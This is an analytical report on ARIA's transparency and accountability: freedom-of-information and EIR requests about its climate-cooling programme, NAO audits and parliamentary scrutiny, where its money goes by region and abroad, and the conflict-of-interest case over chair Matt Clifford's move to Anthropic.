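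The project pages can be very detailed. The funded-projects page of ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* lists a 17-month, £1.25 million project on how the world might govern climate cooling, led by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. About £460,000 of the money goes to the University of Leeds and £220,000 to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The page links to the full grant agreement, with its milestones and deliverables. Readers can also find results of the think tank's work. ARIA's *Who decides?* (November 2026) reported that two studies led by the centre had found that politics and strategic competition tended to drive negotiations more than concern for the climate did.

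These documents are easy to miss. *ARIA The UK's Dubious 'Deeptech' Agency*, published in March 2026, gives useful advice on finding them, which is to keep scrolling down ARIA's programme pages and open the boxes there. The paper is by ETC Group, a campaign organisation that strongly opposes much of ARIA's work.

ARIA's reporting page has the quarterly spending lists, a register of interests and a log of replies to EIR requests. The log is incomplete. It lists 20 replies, but ARIA gave the number 36 to a reply about outdoor experiments in the UK.

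ARIA can change or remove a page at any time, so it is sensible to save a copy.

### Asking ARIA for environmental information

ARIA accepts that the Environmental Information Regulations (EIR) apply to it, so disputes are about whether particular information is environmental. The definition covers the state of air, water, land and living things, including genetically modified organisms. It also covers programmes and activities likely to affect them. A request about ARIA's synthetic plants would therefore probably qualify, while one about AI safety software would be much less likely to.

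The ICO read the definition broadly in March 2025, when it ruled on Democracy for Sale's request about Scoping Our Planet, which funds better ways to measure the climate. The chance of an effect on the environment must be real and "substantially more than remote", but the effect need not be more likely than not. The ICO reasoned that ARIA's money would lead to research, the research to better climate monitoring, and the monitoring to changes in behaviour that would reduce harm to the climate. Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) mocked ARIA for arguing the opposite. Since the ICO accepted such an indirect link, it will probably accept most requests about ARIA's climate and ecology programmes.

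The ruling was a mixed result for Democracy for Sale, which announced it as a victory. ARIA had refused the request in August 2024. At an internal review in October, it still denied that the information was environmental, but it named six funded organisations, gave the value of their awards and disclosed that it had received 140 applications. It released these details before the newsletter complained to the ICO in November.

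The complaint led ARIA to disclose the research outputs that 11 organisations had promised to deliver. ARIA also sent the newsletter the values of the other five awards, which it had published in January 2025 after signing the agreements. It withheld technical details of two projects, one at the University of St Andrews and one at Cranfield University, worth about £856,000 together. The ICO agreed that competitors could exploit those details. It upheld the complaint about delay but not the one about the withheld details, according to its summary, *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2025).

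Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that acted for the newsletter's journalist, described the case as an attempt to find out whether the EIR applied to ARIA. But the ICO's notice records that nobody in the case disputed that they did.

A requester who is unhappy with a reply has 40 working days to ask ARIA for an internal review. After that they can complain to the ICO, and they have 28 days to appeal the ICO's decision to a tribunal. Asking for the review is worthwhile even if a complaint seems inevitable, because ARIA has released more information at that stage.

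### Asking the department, a university or a council

FOIA covers every government department, so anyone can ask ARIA's sponsor department for its correspondence with ARIA, briefings to ministers or papers on board appointments. The department has to search only what it already holds and does not have to obtain documents from ARIA.

openDemocracy used this route to get the government's evidence for the exemption, but waited 11 months for the ICO to order its release. In 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022), barristers called that ruling useful guidance on the exemption for government policy. A requester who meets the same exemption can therefore cite it.

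Many requests to departments fail. Brooke wrote in *The British state is addicted to secrecy* that the government answered just 29% of requests in 2024, the lowest rate since FOI began. She probably meant requests granted in full, since departments send nearly everyone some reply.

FOIA also covers publicly funded universities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scottish universities, such as St Andrews, come under a separate Scottish Act with its own commissioner. A university may hold its application to ARIA, its progress reports and its emails with the programme director. If the research is environmental, the university must instead handle the request under the environmental information rules that apply to it.

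A university that lost a competition may also be able to supply its rejected proposal and any feedback on it, which ARIA does not publish. It might refuse if it still hoped to get funding for the idea elsewhere.

ARIA told the ICO that its grant agreements contain binding confidentiality clauses covering know-how, designs and anything the parties develop during the project. A university may cite such a clause when it refuses a request, but the clause alone does not justify refusal. To rely on commercial confidentiality under the EIR, a public body has to show that disclosure would probably harm somebody's legitimate economic interests and that the public interest favours secrecy. FOIA's absolute exemption for confidences covers only information that the university received from somebody else, so it would not protect the university's own research plans.

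Companies that receive ARIA's money are generally outside both laws, but councils are subject to them. ARIA says that research teams contact landowners and local authorities while they are still comparing possible sites for outdoor experiments, so a request to a council could reveal a site before ARIA confirms it.

### Asking through Parliament

An MP or peer can put a written question to the minister responsible for ARIA. The House of Lords expects an answer within ten working days, and answers in the Commons usually take about a week. Ministers can decline to answer if the information would cost too much to find, and nobody can appeal to the ICO against a poor answer.

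The Scoping Our Planet dispute reached the Lords on 8 July 2025, when Lord Clement-Jones asked what the government thought of ARIA's handling of the request. Lord Vallance replied that ARIA "fully complies with its responsibilities" under the EIR (Hansard). He did not mention that the ICO had ruled less than four months earlier that ARIA had breached the EIR, though he may have been describing ARIA's current practice.

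The exchange did produce a figure for the hours ARIA had spent on requests. A parliamentary question can therefore be a quick way to get a number or commitment on the record, but it is a poor way to get documents.

### What the climate-cooling programme funds

Most of the EIR requests in ARIA's log concern its Exploring Climate Cooling programme, which has £56.8 million for 22 research teams. Most of the teams use computer models, work in laboratories or study social questions, such as what people in South Asia think of climate cooling. ARIA describes five outdoor experiments on its question-and-answer page, also called *Exploring Climate Cooling*.

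| Experiment | Place and timing |
|---|---|
| Pumping seawater on to Arctic sea ice, where it freezes and thickens the ice | Northern Canada, from January 2026 |
| Spraying seawater to make clouds more reflective | Great Barrier Reef, continuing earlier Australian work |
| Spraying seawater to make clouds more reflective | UK, not before 2028 |
| Using drones to charge a patch of fog about the size of a football field | UK, winter 2027 |
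| Exposing milligrams of mineral dust in the stratosphere inside a container, then bringing it back | UK or another country, date not fixed |

ARIA says that the effects of every experiment will disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. In April 2026 the programme director reported in *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) that no UK site had been confirmed.

Opponents object mainly to where the research could lead. ETC Group quotes climate scientists who want governments to agree never to use solar geoengineering. They called the programme "a new escalation in the push to normalize this dangerous set of technologies". Others worry that it will distract governments from cutting emissions. Symes answers that current policies put the world on course for at least 2.8 degrees of warming and that, without evidence, somebody might use these methods with no proper public debate.

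A person in Leigh, near Manchester, reported planes or drones "spraying the sky" and asked ARIA which materials they were using. ARIA replied that it held no such information because it had funded no outdoor experiments in or around Greater Manchester and planned none there.

### What requesters got, and what ARIA refused

Requests for specific documents succeeded. In June 2025, ARIA answered two people by releasing the successful applicants' initial proposals, and warned that many of the projects had since changed. It answered the January 2026 request for a register of projects in 13 days and sent 1,020 pages, including the contracts.

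Four days after sending that request, the same person asked for all correspondence since September 2024 about approvals, legal assessments and public consultation for outdoor experiments, and about how ARIA would handle EIR requests on the programme. ARIA (2026) refused, calling the request "manifestly unreasonable". Its 13 keyword searches had returned 74,764 results, and it estimated that reviewing them at two and a half minutes each would take 3,115 hours.

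That estimate is much too high. About 85% of the results (63,915) came from five searches that did not mention climate cooling or outdoor experiments. One was for any document containing both "legal" and "assessment", and another was for "EIR" alone. ARIA also counted some results twice, because it searched for "outdoor experiments" and then for the same phrase together with words such as "approval".

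Without those results, about 9,000 remain, and reviewing them at ARIA's own rate would take roughly 370 hours. That is about 20 times the limit that would apply to ARIA under FOIA, so ARIA could probably have defended a refusal with a more careful estimate. But the requester had asked for help narrowing the request. ARIA suggested choosing a specific issue or a much shorter period, and said it could give no further advice. It could have offered to search only the emails of the people who approve experiments.

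The ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026), a ruling of 18 May, dealt with another request about the programme. ARIA had first sent a link to its website and then, at internal review, copies of the project proposals. The requester thought ARIA must hold more, but the ICO decided that it probably held nothing else at the time because the programme was at an early stage. A right to information covers only what a public body has already recorded, so someone who asks too soon may get very little.

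### A committee that can speak but cannot stop an experiment

The programme also has an oversight committee of outside experts in climate science, law and ethics, chaired by Piers Forster, a climate scientist at the University of Leeds. In September 2025, Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the exemption from FOI was "not a mandate to operate in secret". He said that the oversight committee's members could see all the information about the projects, had reviewed the proposals that ARIA was planning to fund, and could voice concerns in public at any time without permission.

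Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked whether they could say "Stop". Gur said they could not. He thought a committee with the final decision would have to be conservative, and ARIA would lose the variety it wanted in its research.

The right to speak publicly gives the committee some influence, because ARIA would find it awkward to go ahead after an open objection. But ARIA's leadership approves the committee's members, and only about half of them had joined in time to help select projects. The committee's first public statement, *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025), congratulated the winning teams, though it also said geoengineering was controversial and "should be debated".

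ARIA has promised to publish the committee's advice on each outdoor experiment before it begins, along with the chief executive's reply, and to explain any disagreement. The Arctic ice project was the first case. On 9 December 2025, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding it, provided that ARIA confirmed the team had followed all relevant laws, including those on Indigenous rights, and that the team continued to engage respectfully with local communities. Nine days later Gur, the chief executive, approved the money on condition that the programme team commission an independent legal assessment (ARIA, 2025). Because Gur and the committee agreed, the exchange does not show how ARIA would treat advice it disliked.

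### ETC Group's criticism and ARIA's answer

ETC Group argues that ARIA's exemptions, its broad legal powers and the business interests of its leaders let the agency fund risky technologies with too little scrutiny. The group dismisses the claim that FOIA would make programme directors timid as "limp". Professor Philip Bond had told MPs that people find it psychologically easier to take risks if they don't feel "under a microscope".

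The report is openly hostile and makes mistakes. It calls the ICO complaint a "court case", for example, and leaves out what ARIA released before that complaint. But one of its stronger points is easy to check. According to ETC Group, ARIA's annual reports show that the board's committee on ethics and social responsibility met only once in the agency's first two years. Gur had told MPs that ARIA kept a board committee informed about its approach to each programme. Committee members can read papers between meetings, but one meeting in two years gives them little time to ask questions about what they read.

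ARIA had already answered the complaint about secrecy in December 2025, when it replied to the EIR request about its exemption. It repeated ministers' argument about the burden on a small team, but added that it was committed to "building in public". It said it published every programme thesis before inviting applications and publicised every research project it funded.

That is a fair answer to the charge that ARIA hides what it funds, but it does not address ETC Group's complaint about accountability, because ARIA still decides which documents the public sees.

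### Whether ARIA published before it came under pressure

ETC Group suggests that ARIA may publish so much on its website because of the Environmental Information Regulations. The dates for the climate programme only partly support this.

| Material | Date of release | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | September 2024 | ARIA's normal funding process |
| Names of the funded teams | May 2025 | ARIA's announcement of the awards |
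| Initial project proposals | June 2025 | Two EIR requests |
| Contracts with the teams | January 2026 | An EIR request |
| Correspondence about outdoor experiments | Not released | ARIA refused the EIR request |

ARIA described its plans in its *Exploring Climate Cooling Call for proposals* (2024), published on 13 September 2024, well before the wave of requests in spring 2025. *Reflections on a year of discovery* (2024), which ARIA published the same day, described how Symes had been seeking outside views on the programme since December 2023. Gur told MPs that the idea of an oversight committee came from that early feedback.

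ARIA released the more detailed documents later, when people asked for them. In its February 2026 refusal, it directed the requester to its website for project descriptions but to its earlier letter for the contracts. This suggests that the contracts were not yet online, although ARIA now links to them from the project page. ARIA may have intended to publish them without being asked once the terms were final.

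Voluntary openness has also produced information that FOIA would not. ARIA makes every team in the programme, whether from a university or a private company, sign a pledge to publish its experimental data. FOIA could not make ARIA hand over data it did not hold, or require its chief executive to write a public letter explaining a decision.

A right to information also lets the person asking choose the subject, gives ARIA a deadline, and allows a regulator to check a refusal. The climate programme may be unusually open partly because it is unusually controversial, and not only because of the EIR. But if ARIA took the grant agreements for its climate projects offline, anyone could still request them under the EIR. Nobody outside government could make ARIA release the equivalent documents for projects unrelated to the environment.

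## Checking ARIA's spending through auditors, ministers and Parliament

Ministers offered scrutiny by auditors and select committees as a substitute for FOIA. These bodies and ARIA's sponsor department can ask about any ARIA programme, not only environmental ones, so their record so far is a fair test of the ministers' argument.

### The auditor's opinion

According to ARIA, Gareth Davies, the Comptroller and Auditor General, signed the NAO's certificate for the agency's 2025–26 accounts on 8 July 2026 and gave two clean opinions. The first was that the accounts gave a true and fair view of ARIA's finances. The second, on what auditors call regularity, was that ARIA had, in all material respects, spent its money on the purposes Parliament intended and followed the rules that govern its transactions. He had no observations to make.

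The NAO can also carry out a value-for-money study, which examines how well a public body used its money. It appears never to have published one on ARIA, or any report objecting to ARIA's exemptions. Lord Morse had already left the NAO when he voted to bring ARIA under FOIA, so his vote isn't evidence of the NAO's view. The National Audit Act 1983 bars the NAO from questioning the merits of a policy objective, but the NAO could examine what the exemptions had cost or saved.

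The NAO has given some indirect support to ARIA's appetite for risk by advising UKRI to embrace well-managed risk. But UKRI has to follow FOIA and procurement law, so this advice doesn't support ARIA's exemptions from them. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, told MPs that having the agency's appetite for risk written into law was "extremely helpful", including in its dealings with the NAO (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025).

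### What a clean audit leaves out

Auditors look for errors large enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) does not give the threshold the NAO used, but 1% of spending, a common starting point, would be about £1.5 million. According to the report, ARIA signed 27 small "seed" awards worth £15 million in total, or about £560,000 each on average. An auditor could miss a problem with one of these and still be right to give a clean opinion.

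The procurement exemption also limits what auditors can treat as irregular, because that depends on the rules that apply to each body. If UKRI bought a large office service without a competition and had no lawful reason to skip one, its auditors could treat the spending as irregular, but ARIA could make the same purchase without breaking procurement law. The main rules Davies considered included the ARIA Act, employment law, tax law and the Treasury's guide to managing public money, but not procurement law.

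Davies gave no opinion on most of the annual report outside the accounts, though he checked it for inconsistencies with them and with what he had learned during the audit. Readers therefore have only ARIA's word for some of its achievements. For example, Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive since February 2026, writes that one team built a battery prototype in three months, which could have taken up to four years with traditional funding.

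ARIA also recorded £20,492 of "fruitless payments", meaning payments that bring no benefit, without explaining what they were for. The sum is tiny, but a member of the public could have asked about it if FOIA applied.

Mazars, now called Forvis Mazars, remains ARIA's internal auditor. In 2025–26 it reviewed the diversity of job applicants, data governance, programme monitoring and relations with partner organisations. It rated ARIA's work on applicant diversity "Moderate" and the rest "Substantial", its highest rating. None of the four was the yearly report on purchasing that ministers had promised. That report may exist separately, but ARIA's annual report does not mention it.

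ARIA's total fees for internal and external audit fell from £147,000 to £134,000 in 2025–26, even though its spending was much higher. The amount of checking does not seem to have grown with spending, although fees are only a rough guide to thoroughness and auditors may need less time once they know a client.

### How the department releases the money

At a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing in September 2025, Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, asked a dozen questions to find out how closely officials supervised ARIA's spending. Clifford and Gur said that the government had approved a single business case for the whole agency. ARIA draws money when it needs it and explains what the money is for, but nobody has to approve the request. Clifford called these exchanges a "finance-to-finance conversation", and Gur said they did not cover individual programmes.

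Malthouse also asked whether officials had told ARIA to find savings the previous year, when the Treasury was looking for cuts in every department. Neither man knew of any such request, and Malthouse concluded that ARIA's funding was simply a "bung".

ARIA drew £137.5 million from DSIT in 2025–26 and had £13.1 million in cash at the end of the year, so it was not holding a large amount of unspent money.

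The department does have ways to monitor ARIA. Gur said he met a senior official every month or two, and the same official attended three of the board's four meetings in 2025–26 as an observer. The Treasury examined ARIA's budget closely during the 2025 spending review. Officials also track its total spending. In 2024–25 ARIA spent £3.1 million more than its target of £27.6 million, and the following year it spent £31.7 million less than its limit.

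ARIA defends the underspend by saying it doesn't aim to spend its whole limit, because it moves money between projects as results come in. This is sensible, since rushing to spend before a deadline is a common cause of waste. But the total alone doesn't show whether ARIA stopped weak projects or was slow to start good ones.

ARIA has stronger controls over the teams it funds. It usually pays them in arrears, after checking their claims, and can end an agreement with 60 days' notice. At the end of March 2026 it still had £370 million to pay under existing agreements, so it could save a good deal of money by cancelling projects that went badly.

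The department supervises ARIA lightly because ARIA is meant to be independent. If officials approved every programme, programme directors would soon learn to propose the kind officials liked. But light supervision also depends on officials' goodwill. Clifford told MPs that civil servants had respected the spirit of the ARIA Act as well as its letter, and that he and his colleagues had negotiated at length with the Treasury to establish these habits.

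Some of those officials may no longer be responsible for ARIA. In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and divide its work among three departments, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). BIST, which took over responsibility for ARIA, can supervise it more closely when it wants to. In September BIST required fortnightly reports on the safeguards around Clifford's new job at an AI company, according to the minister responsible for ARIA (McDonald, 2026).

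### Questions from Parliament

Shortly before stepping down as the government's chief scientific adviser, Lord Vallance advised Parliament to "leave the CEO alone" and question ARIA's chair instead. He wanted the chief executive to be free to be ambitious and to fail at some things.

This was poor advice on spending, because ARIA's chief executive is also its accounting officer, the person who must answer for the proper use of its money. A committee that heard only from the chair would not hear from the person most accountable for the spending.

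Parliament has not followed the advice. Gur appeared with Clifford before the Commons committee on 3 September 2025, more than two and a half years after ARIA opened. Dame Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, called it the members' first opportunity to hear from ARIA about its work. Fisher appeared before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee a year later. Gur told MPs that hearings would "probably just be boring" if they were too frequent, because research takes time. But ARIA signs more than £200 million of new agreements a year, and MPs could usefully ask about those long before the research produces results.

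About a fifth of the questions at the 2025 hearing were about AI policy in general rather than ARIA, including copyright and offensive answers from the chatbot Grok. Onwurah, who had warned of "contracts for mates" at ARIA in 2021, did ask why the agency was exempt from freedom-of-information law when DARPA was not. Clifford replied that it would be worse if ARIA were subject to FOI but much less transparent than it was now. Onwurah thanked him and moved on, although FOIA lets public bodies publish as much as they like voluntarily, so ARIA could be subject to it without becoming less transparent.

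She also asked about ARIA's slow start. Citing Research Professional News, she said the agency had spent just £16.5 million on research in two years and had almost £600 million left. Gur answered that this was "exactly as expected in terms of the timeline and scale".

ARIA's own reports contradict him. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024) says that the agency opened later than expected, so its funding would not follow the original business case. The next annual report repeated this only two months before the hearing. Clifford was more forthcoming, saying that ARIA could not legally exist until it had a chief financial officer and that the person it chose had a very long notice period.

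By March 2026 ARIA had spent about £190 million, less than a quarter of the roughly £800 million it was originally allocated for the five years to 2025–26. The delay was not necessarily wasteful, because the first programme directors needed time to design their programmes. But ARIA spent about four-fifths of the £190 million in 2025–26, so its clean record on larger sums covers only one year.

### Regional distribution

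Steve Race, a Labour MP, told Gur that more than half of ARIA's funding went to London and the South East. Gur replied that programme directors chose the proposals that best fitted their aims, and sometimes preferred an idea from a junior researcher to one from a famous name. He thought well-known institutions in the South East had probably been quicker to apply, and said ARIA was making more effort elsewhere. Two programme directors were about to tour eight or nine regions.

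The table shows how ARIA's new awards were divided by value before and after the hearing.

| Location | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0% | 31.5% |
| East of England | 14.9% | 27.6% |
| South East | 15.2% | 8.5% |
| North West | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| Yorkshire and the Humber | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| South West | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| Scotland | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| West Midlands | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| North East | 3.3% | 0.7% |
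| Outside the UK | 9.9% | 14.6% |

The balance improved on Race's measure, because the combined share of London and the South East fell from 51% to 40%. But the share of the East of England, which includes Cambridge, nearly doubled, and that of the rest of the UK fell from 24% to 18%. Allison Gardner, a West Midlands MP, had asked why her region received only 0.8%. Gur said ARIA should look into it, and the next year the figure was 1.0%. Neither list includes Wales, Northern Ireland or the East Midlands, although Gur told the committee that almost every region was involved in ARIA's work.

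One year's figures can mislead, because a single large award can greatly change a region's share. In February 2026, ARIA announced a £50 million laboratory for testing AI hardware, and its new awards for the whole year came to £221 million. But ARIA also has a target for geographical diversity in the early stage, when directors consult researchers and shape their programmes. Only three of the eight new programmes met it, though ARIA called the shortfalls marginal.

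Parliament never told ARIA to spread its money evenly across regions, so this pattern is not a misuse of funds. It may reflect where the strongest applicants work. MPs can't tell whether ARIA was overlooking good teams without knowing how many applied from each region and how well reviewers rated them, and the annual report includes neither figure.

### Money for American organisations

ARIA accepts applications from abroad. Gur told MPs that overseas applicants had to convince the agency that funding them would benefit the UK, either by making a programme more likely to succeed or by bringing research to the country. Motif, an American brain technology company, set up a British subsidiary to work with MintNeuro, a UK-based firm. By September 2025 seven organisations had set up such subsidiaries.

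The share of new awards that went abroad rose by almost half in 2025–26, but ARIA awarded less money in total that year. The amount going abroad rose only from about £29 million to £32 million. The annual report names 16 countries, including the United States, but gives no figure for any of them. It also doesn't explain whether a British subsidiary of an American company counts as British. ARIA's quarterly lists name most recipients, so a reader could estimate the American total, but only after finding out who owned each recipient.

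Some of the American links come through ARIA's Activation Partners, organisations that help researchers start companies, build prototypes or find collaborators. ARIA signed agreements worth £61 million with the first group of partners. It reported that at least five US organisations, including two venture capital funds, had decided to bring their expertise to Britain because of its plans. The partners must do their ARIA-funded work in the UK, and the venture funds cannot invest ARIA's money in companies.

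Members of the Lords committee pressed Fisher about American partners on 8 September 2026. She told them that the benefits of working with US-based organisations outweighed the risks, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). She also said that keeping science companies in the UK was "not only Aria's responsibility".

That is partly reasonable, since ARIA does not set taxes or decide where British pension funds invest. But it does choose its partners, and a young company with American backers may find it easier to move to the United States. According to ARIA's annual report, the British programme of Fifty Years, an American venture capital firm, has helped scientists start 26 companies, which have raised over £7.5 million. The report does not show where the investors are based or how many of the companies have stayed in Britain.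 Peers need that information to judge whether Fisher is right about the benefits.

Two weeks after the hearing, ARIA announced five more partners in ARIA's *Building on what works and going further* (2026).

### Failures that the checks would catch or miss

Auditors, officials and committees look for different things, and some kinds of failure are much easier for them to find than others.

| Failure | Who would probably notice | What could hide it |
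|---|---|---|
| A team claims money for work it did not do | ARIA's finance staff or the NAO | The sum is too small to affect the audit opinion |
| ARIA spends money outside its legal powers | The NAO | The powers are broad |
| ARIA misses its yearly budget by a wide margin | The department | Very little, because ARIA publishes the totals |
| Most of the money goes to a few places | MPs and peers | The published categories are broad |
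| ARIA pays too much for a service it bought without competition | Possibly the internal auditors | They may not review purchasing that year |
| A programme director picks a weak team over a strong one | Colleagues or outside reviewers | ARIA does not publish their reasoning |

A bad choice of team is particularly hard to detect at ARIA because the agency expects most of its projects to fall short. A bold project that failed for good scientific reasons looks the same in the accounts as one that failed because the team was never good enough, and only the documents from when ARIA chose the team could show the difference.

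ARIA has its own checks on these choices. Outside experts review proposals, and programme directors assess every project each quarter. One director decided within six months that two projects were not what he had expected and moved to close them. This is a good sign, but the directors also choose the projects they assess, and the board stays out of individual decisions.

Gur told MPs that if he and his 16 programme directors sat around a table, one of them would know exactly why ARIA had made any particular decision. That is reassuring only while those people work there, and in early 2026 Gur and the chief financial officer left their posts within six weeks of each other. Their successors and any later investigator have to rely on written records.

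The NAO could fill part of this gap with a value-for-money study, which would need no change in the law. Its staff could sample awards and check whether directors had recorded their reasons, how they had answered reviewers' objections and how quickly they had stopped weak projects. They could also check whether freedom from procurement law had saved the months that ministers said it would. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, who question officials about government spending, usually work from NAO reports, so a study would give them better evidence than ARIA's own account. ARIA's first programme projects began in July 2024 and its programmes normally last three to five years, so 2027 would be a sensible time to start the study.

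## Handling conflicts of interest: the chair's move to Anthropic

Audits mostly examine money ARIA has already spent, but somebody has to deal with a conflict of interest before it affects a decision. ARIA and its sponsor department faced a prominent conflict in the summer of 2026. Matt Clifford had chaired ARIA since July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He took a full-time job at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, and at first planned to keep both posts.

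### How the case unfolded

Most of the dates below come from a letter by McDonald (2026), the science minister.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learn that Clifford intends to join Anthropic |
| August | The sponsor department (BIST) agrees safeguards that would let him stay as chair |
| 2 September | The job becomes public |
| 4 September | Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, writes to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan |
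| 6 September | Clifford decides to step down from ARIA |
| 7 September | Clifford announces the decision, and Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, writes to the business secretary |
| 18 September | McDonald replies to Onwurah |
| 6 November | Clifford's agreed last day as chair |

McDonald said BIST would begin looking for a new chair during the last two months. It does not appear to have named one by early December.

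Clifford's new job was to lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of 70, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Those governments include Britain's, which appoints ARIA's chair and pays for the agency. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence like those it held with other AI providers, according to a report by the news site Sifted described in The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026).

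### Whether recusal was enough

Anthropic and ARIA thought Clifford could do both jobs if he recused himself from certain business. Anthropic said he took no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and had no access to them. ARIA's executives handled those discussions behind an "ethical wall", with outside lawyers. ARIA said BIST had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed robust safeguards.

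ARIA's structure gives this position some support. The board stays out of decisions on programmes and projects, so Clifford would not normally have chosen which AI researchers received money.

The chair's power over appointments weakened this separation. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, the chair appoints ARIA's executives after consulting the other non-executive members, and the Secretary of State can refuse consent only on national security grounds. The people negotiating with Anthropic could therefore owe their jobs to an Anthropic executive. McDonald's letter does not mention appointments.

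Onwurah called the overlap "a clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), because much of the research ARIA funds concerns AI or uses it. This makes recusal difficult. A chair who withdrew from all AI-related business would miss a large part of the agency's work, but one who withdrew only from business naming Anthropic would still hear about its competitors.

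*Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026), an opinion article for openDemocracy, argued that Clifford, as ARIA's chair, could see confidential information about the value and activities of British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had been buying start-ups, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. Darling gave no example of a company funded by ARIA that Anthropic wanted, but his general point is sound, because people who recuse themselves from a decision still know what they have already read.

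Tom Brake of Unlock Democracy objected more broadly that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy straight into a private company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. This applies less to Clifford's work at ARIA than to his time as the prime minister's AI adviser, a post he left in 2025, so resigning from ARIA did not address it.

As The Next Web noted, nobody has alleged that Clifford acted improperly. He said he was leaving to keep his new job from becoming "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, because MPs can make a position very uncomfortable without formally demanding a resignation. BIST had approved the arrangement and had no obvious reason to ask him to go.

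### The safeguards

McDonald described two sets of safeguards that BIST's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official, had agreed. The first dated from August, when Clifford still planned to stay, and the second covered Clifford's last two months.

| Subject | August | Last two months |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Clifford withdraws from any that people could consider to benefit Anthropic | He withdraws from discussions and decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that benefit Anthropic disproportionately |
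| Information | He must not use what he learns at ARIA to Anthropic's advantage | The same, and ARIA must not share sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector inappropriately |
| Partnerships | Not mentioned | ARIA and Anthropic agree no partnerships |
| Publicity | Not mentioned | He must not use his position as chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile |
| Anthropic's public positions | Not mentioned | He considers whether any conflict with his duties at ARIA, and raises concerns early |
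| Checking | BIST keeps the arrangements under review | ARIA reports to BIST every fortnight on any use of the safeguards |

McDonald gave only an outline of the August safeguards, so they may have covered more than this.

The ban on partnerships is the firmest of these rules because an outsider could tell whether ARIA had broken it, though it is unclear whether renewing or enlarging ARIA's existing licence would count as one. The rules on decisions and information depend much more on judgement. If a new ARIA programme on AI security could help every AI company, for example, somebody would have to decide whether Anthropic would gain disproportionately. The letter does not specify who would decide this if Clifford and ARIA disagreed.

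BIST can use the fortnightly reports to check, but ARIA writes them. If Clifford read a paper he should have avoided and nobody at ARIA noticed, BIST would not learn of it from the report. This is a modest risk over two months, but under the August arrangement it would have lasted for as long as he held both jobs.

### What the committees asked and what they learned

Onwurah asked four questions about ARIA in her letter of 4 September. Three days later she welcomed the resignation but said that important questions remained and that she wanted the conflict-of-interest assessments. Byrne asked six questions, some of which overlapped with Onwurah's, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026).

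| Question | Who asked | How far McDonald's letter answers it |
|---|---|---|
| When did Clifford tell the business secretary about the job? | Byrne | Partly. Officials learned on 31 July, but McDonald gave no date for ministers |
| What were the safeguards? | Both | Mostly. He listed the later ones and outlined those from August |
| How did officials assess the conflict? | Both | Partly. They followed the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, but he did not explain how they applied it |
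| What would stop valuable information from reaching Anthropic? | Onwurah | Partly. He described a duty not to misuse information, but no way to detect misuse |
| Did officials consider how the arrangement would look? | Byrne | Partly. They considered perceived conflicts, but he did not give their reasoning |
| Will the government release the assessment? | Both | Not answered |
| Will it review the rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies? | Byrne | Partly. He asked officials to look at BIST's own handling of conflicts |
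| When is a conflict too serious for recusal? | Onwurah | Not answered |

Byrne wanted a reply by 11 September, but BIST does not seem to have published one. He also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation, although the committee's job is to scrutinise BIST.

Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal was the most useful for future cases. Officials had concluded in August that the chair of a public funder could also represent one of its suppliers to governments. McDonald could have defended that decision if they still believed it in September, or explained where the limit now lay if they had changed their minds. Instead, he wrote that he was confident in the safeguards for the last two months, a much easier arrangement to defend.

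The government has published a risk assessment of a similar move before. An official committee considered the former prime minister Rishi Sunak's application to become an adviser to Anthropic. Its letter, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, names the six members who took part and describes the company's dealings with the government, including an agreement signed in February 2025 to explore uses of AI. Different rules applied because Sunak had already left office, but the letter shows that officials can discuss such risks in public.

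The reorganisation of government may have contributed to the confusion. BIST was only weeks old when officials learned of Clifford's plans, and it had an interim permanent secretary. Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, but the science minister answered her questions about ARIA. McDonald did not blame the reorganisation, though he described BIST as a new department when he announced the review of its processes.

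### ARIA's own rules on conflicts

ARIA already had a written *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024), which applies to everyone who works with the agency. It defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that an outside interest will impair someone's judgement. It also covers perceived conflicts, where an observer could reasonably believe that a conflict exists. The interests of a person's partner, siblings, children and parents count, as do those of anyone else close enough to affect that person's decisions.

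Staff and board members must disclose existing conflicts on their first day and later ones as soon as possible. This includes conflicts that "seem reasonably likely to arise", so someone who is likely to be offered a job has to disclose that before accepting it. Failure to disclose can lead to disciplinary action.

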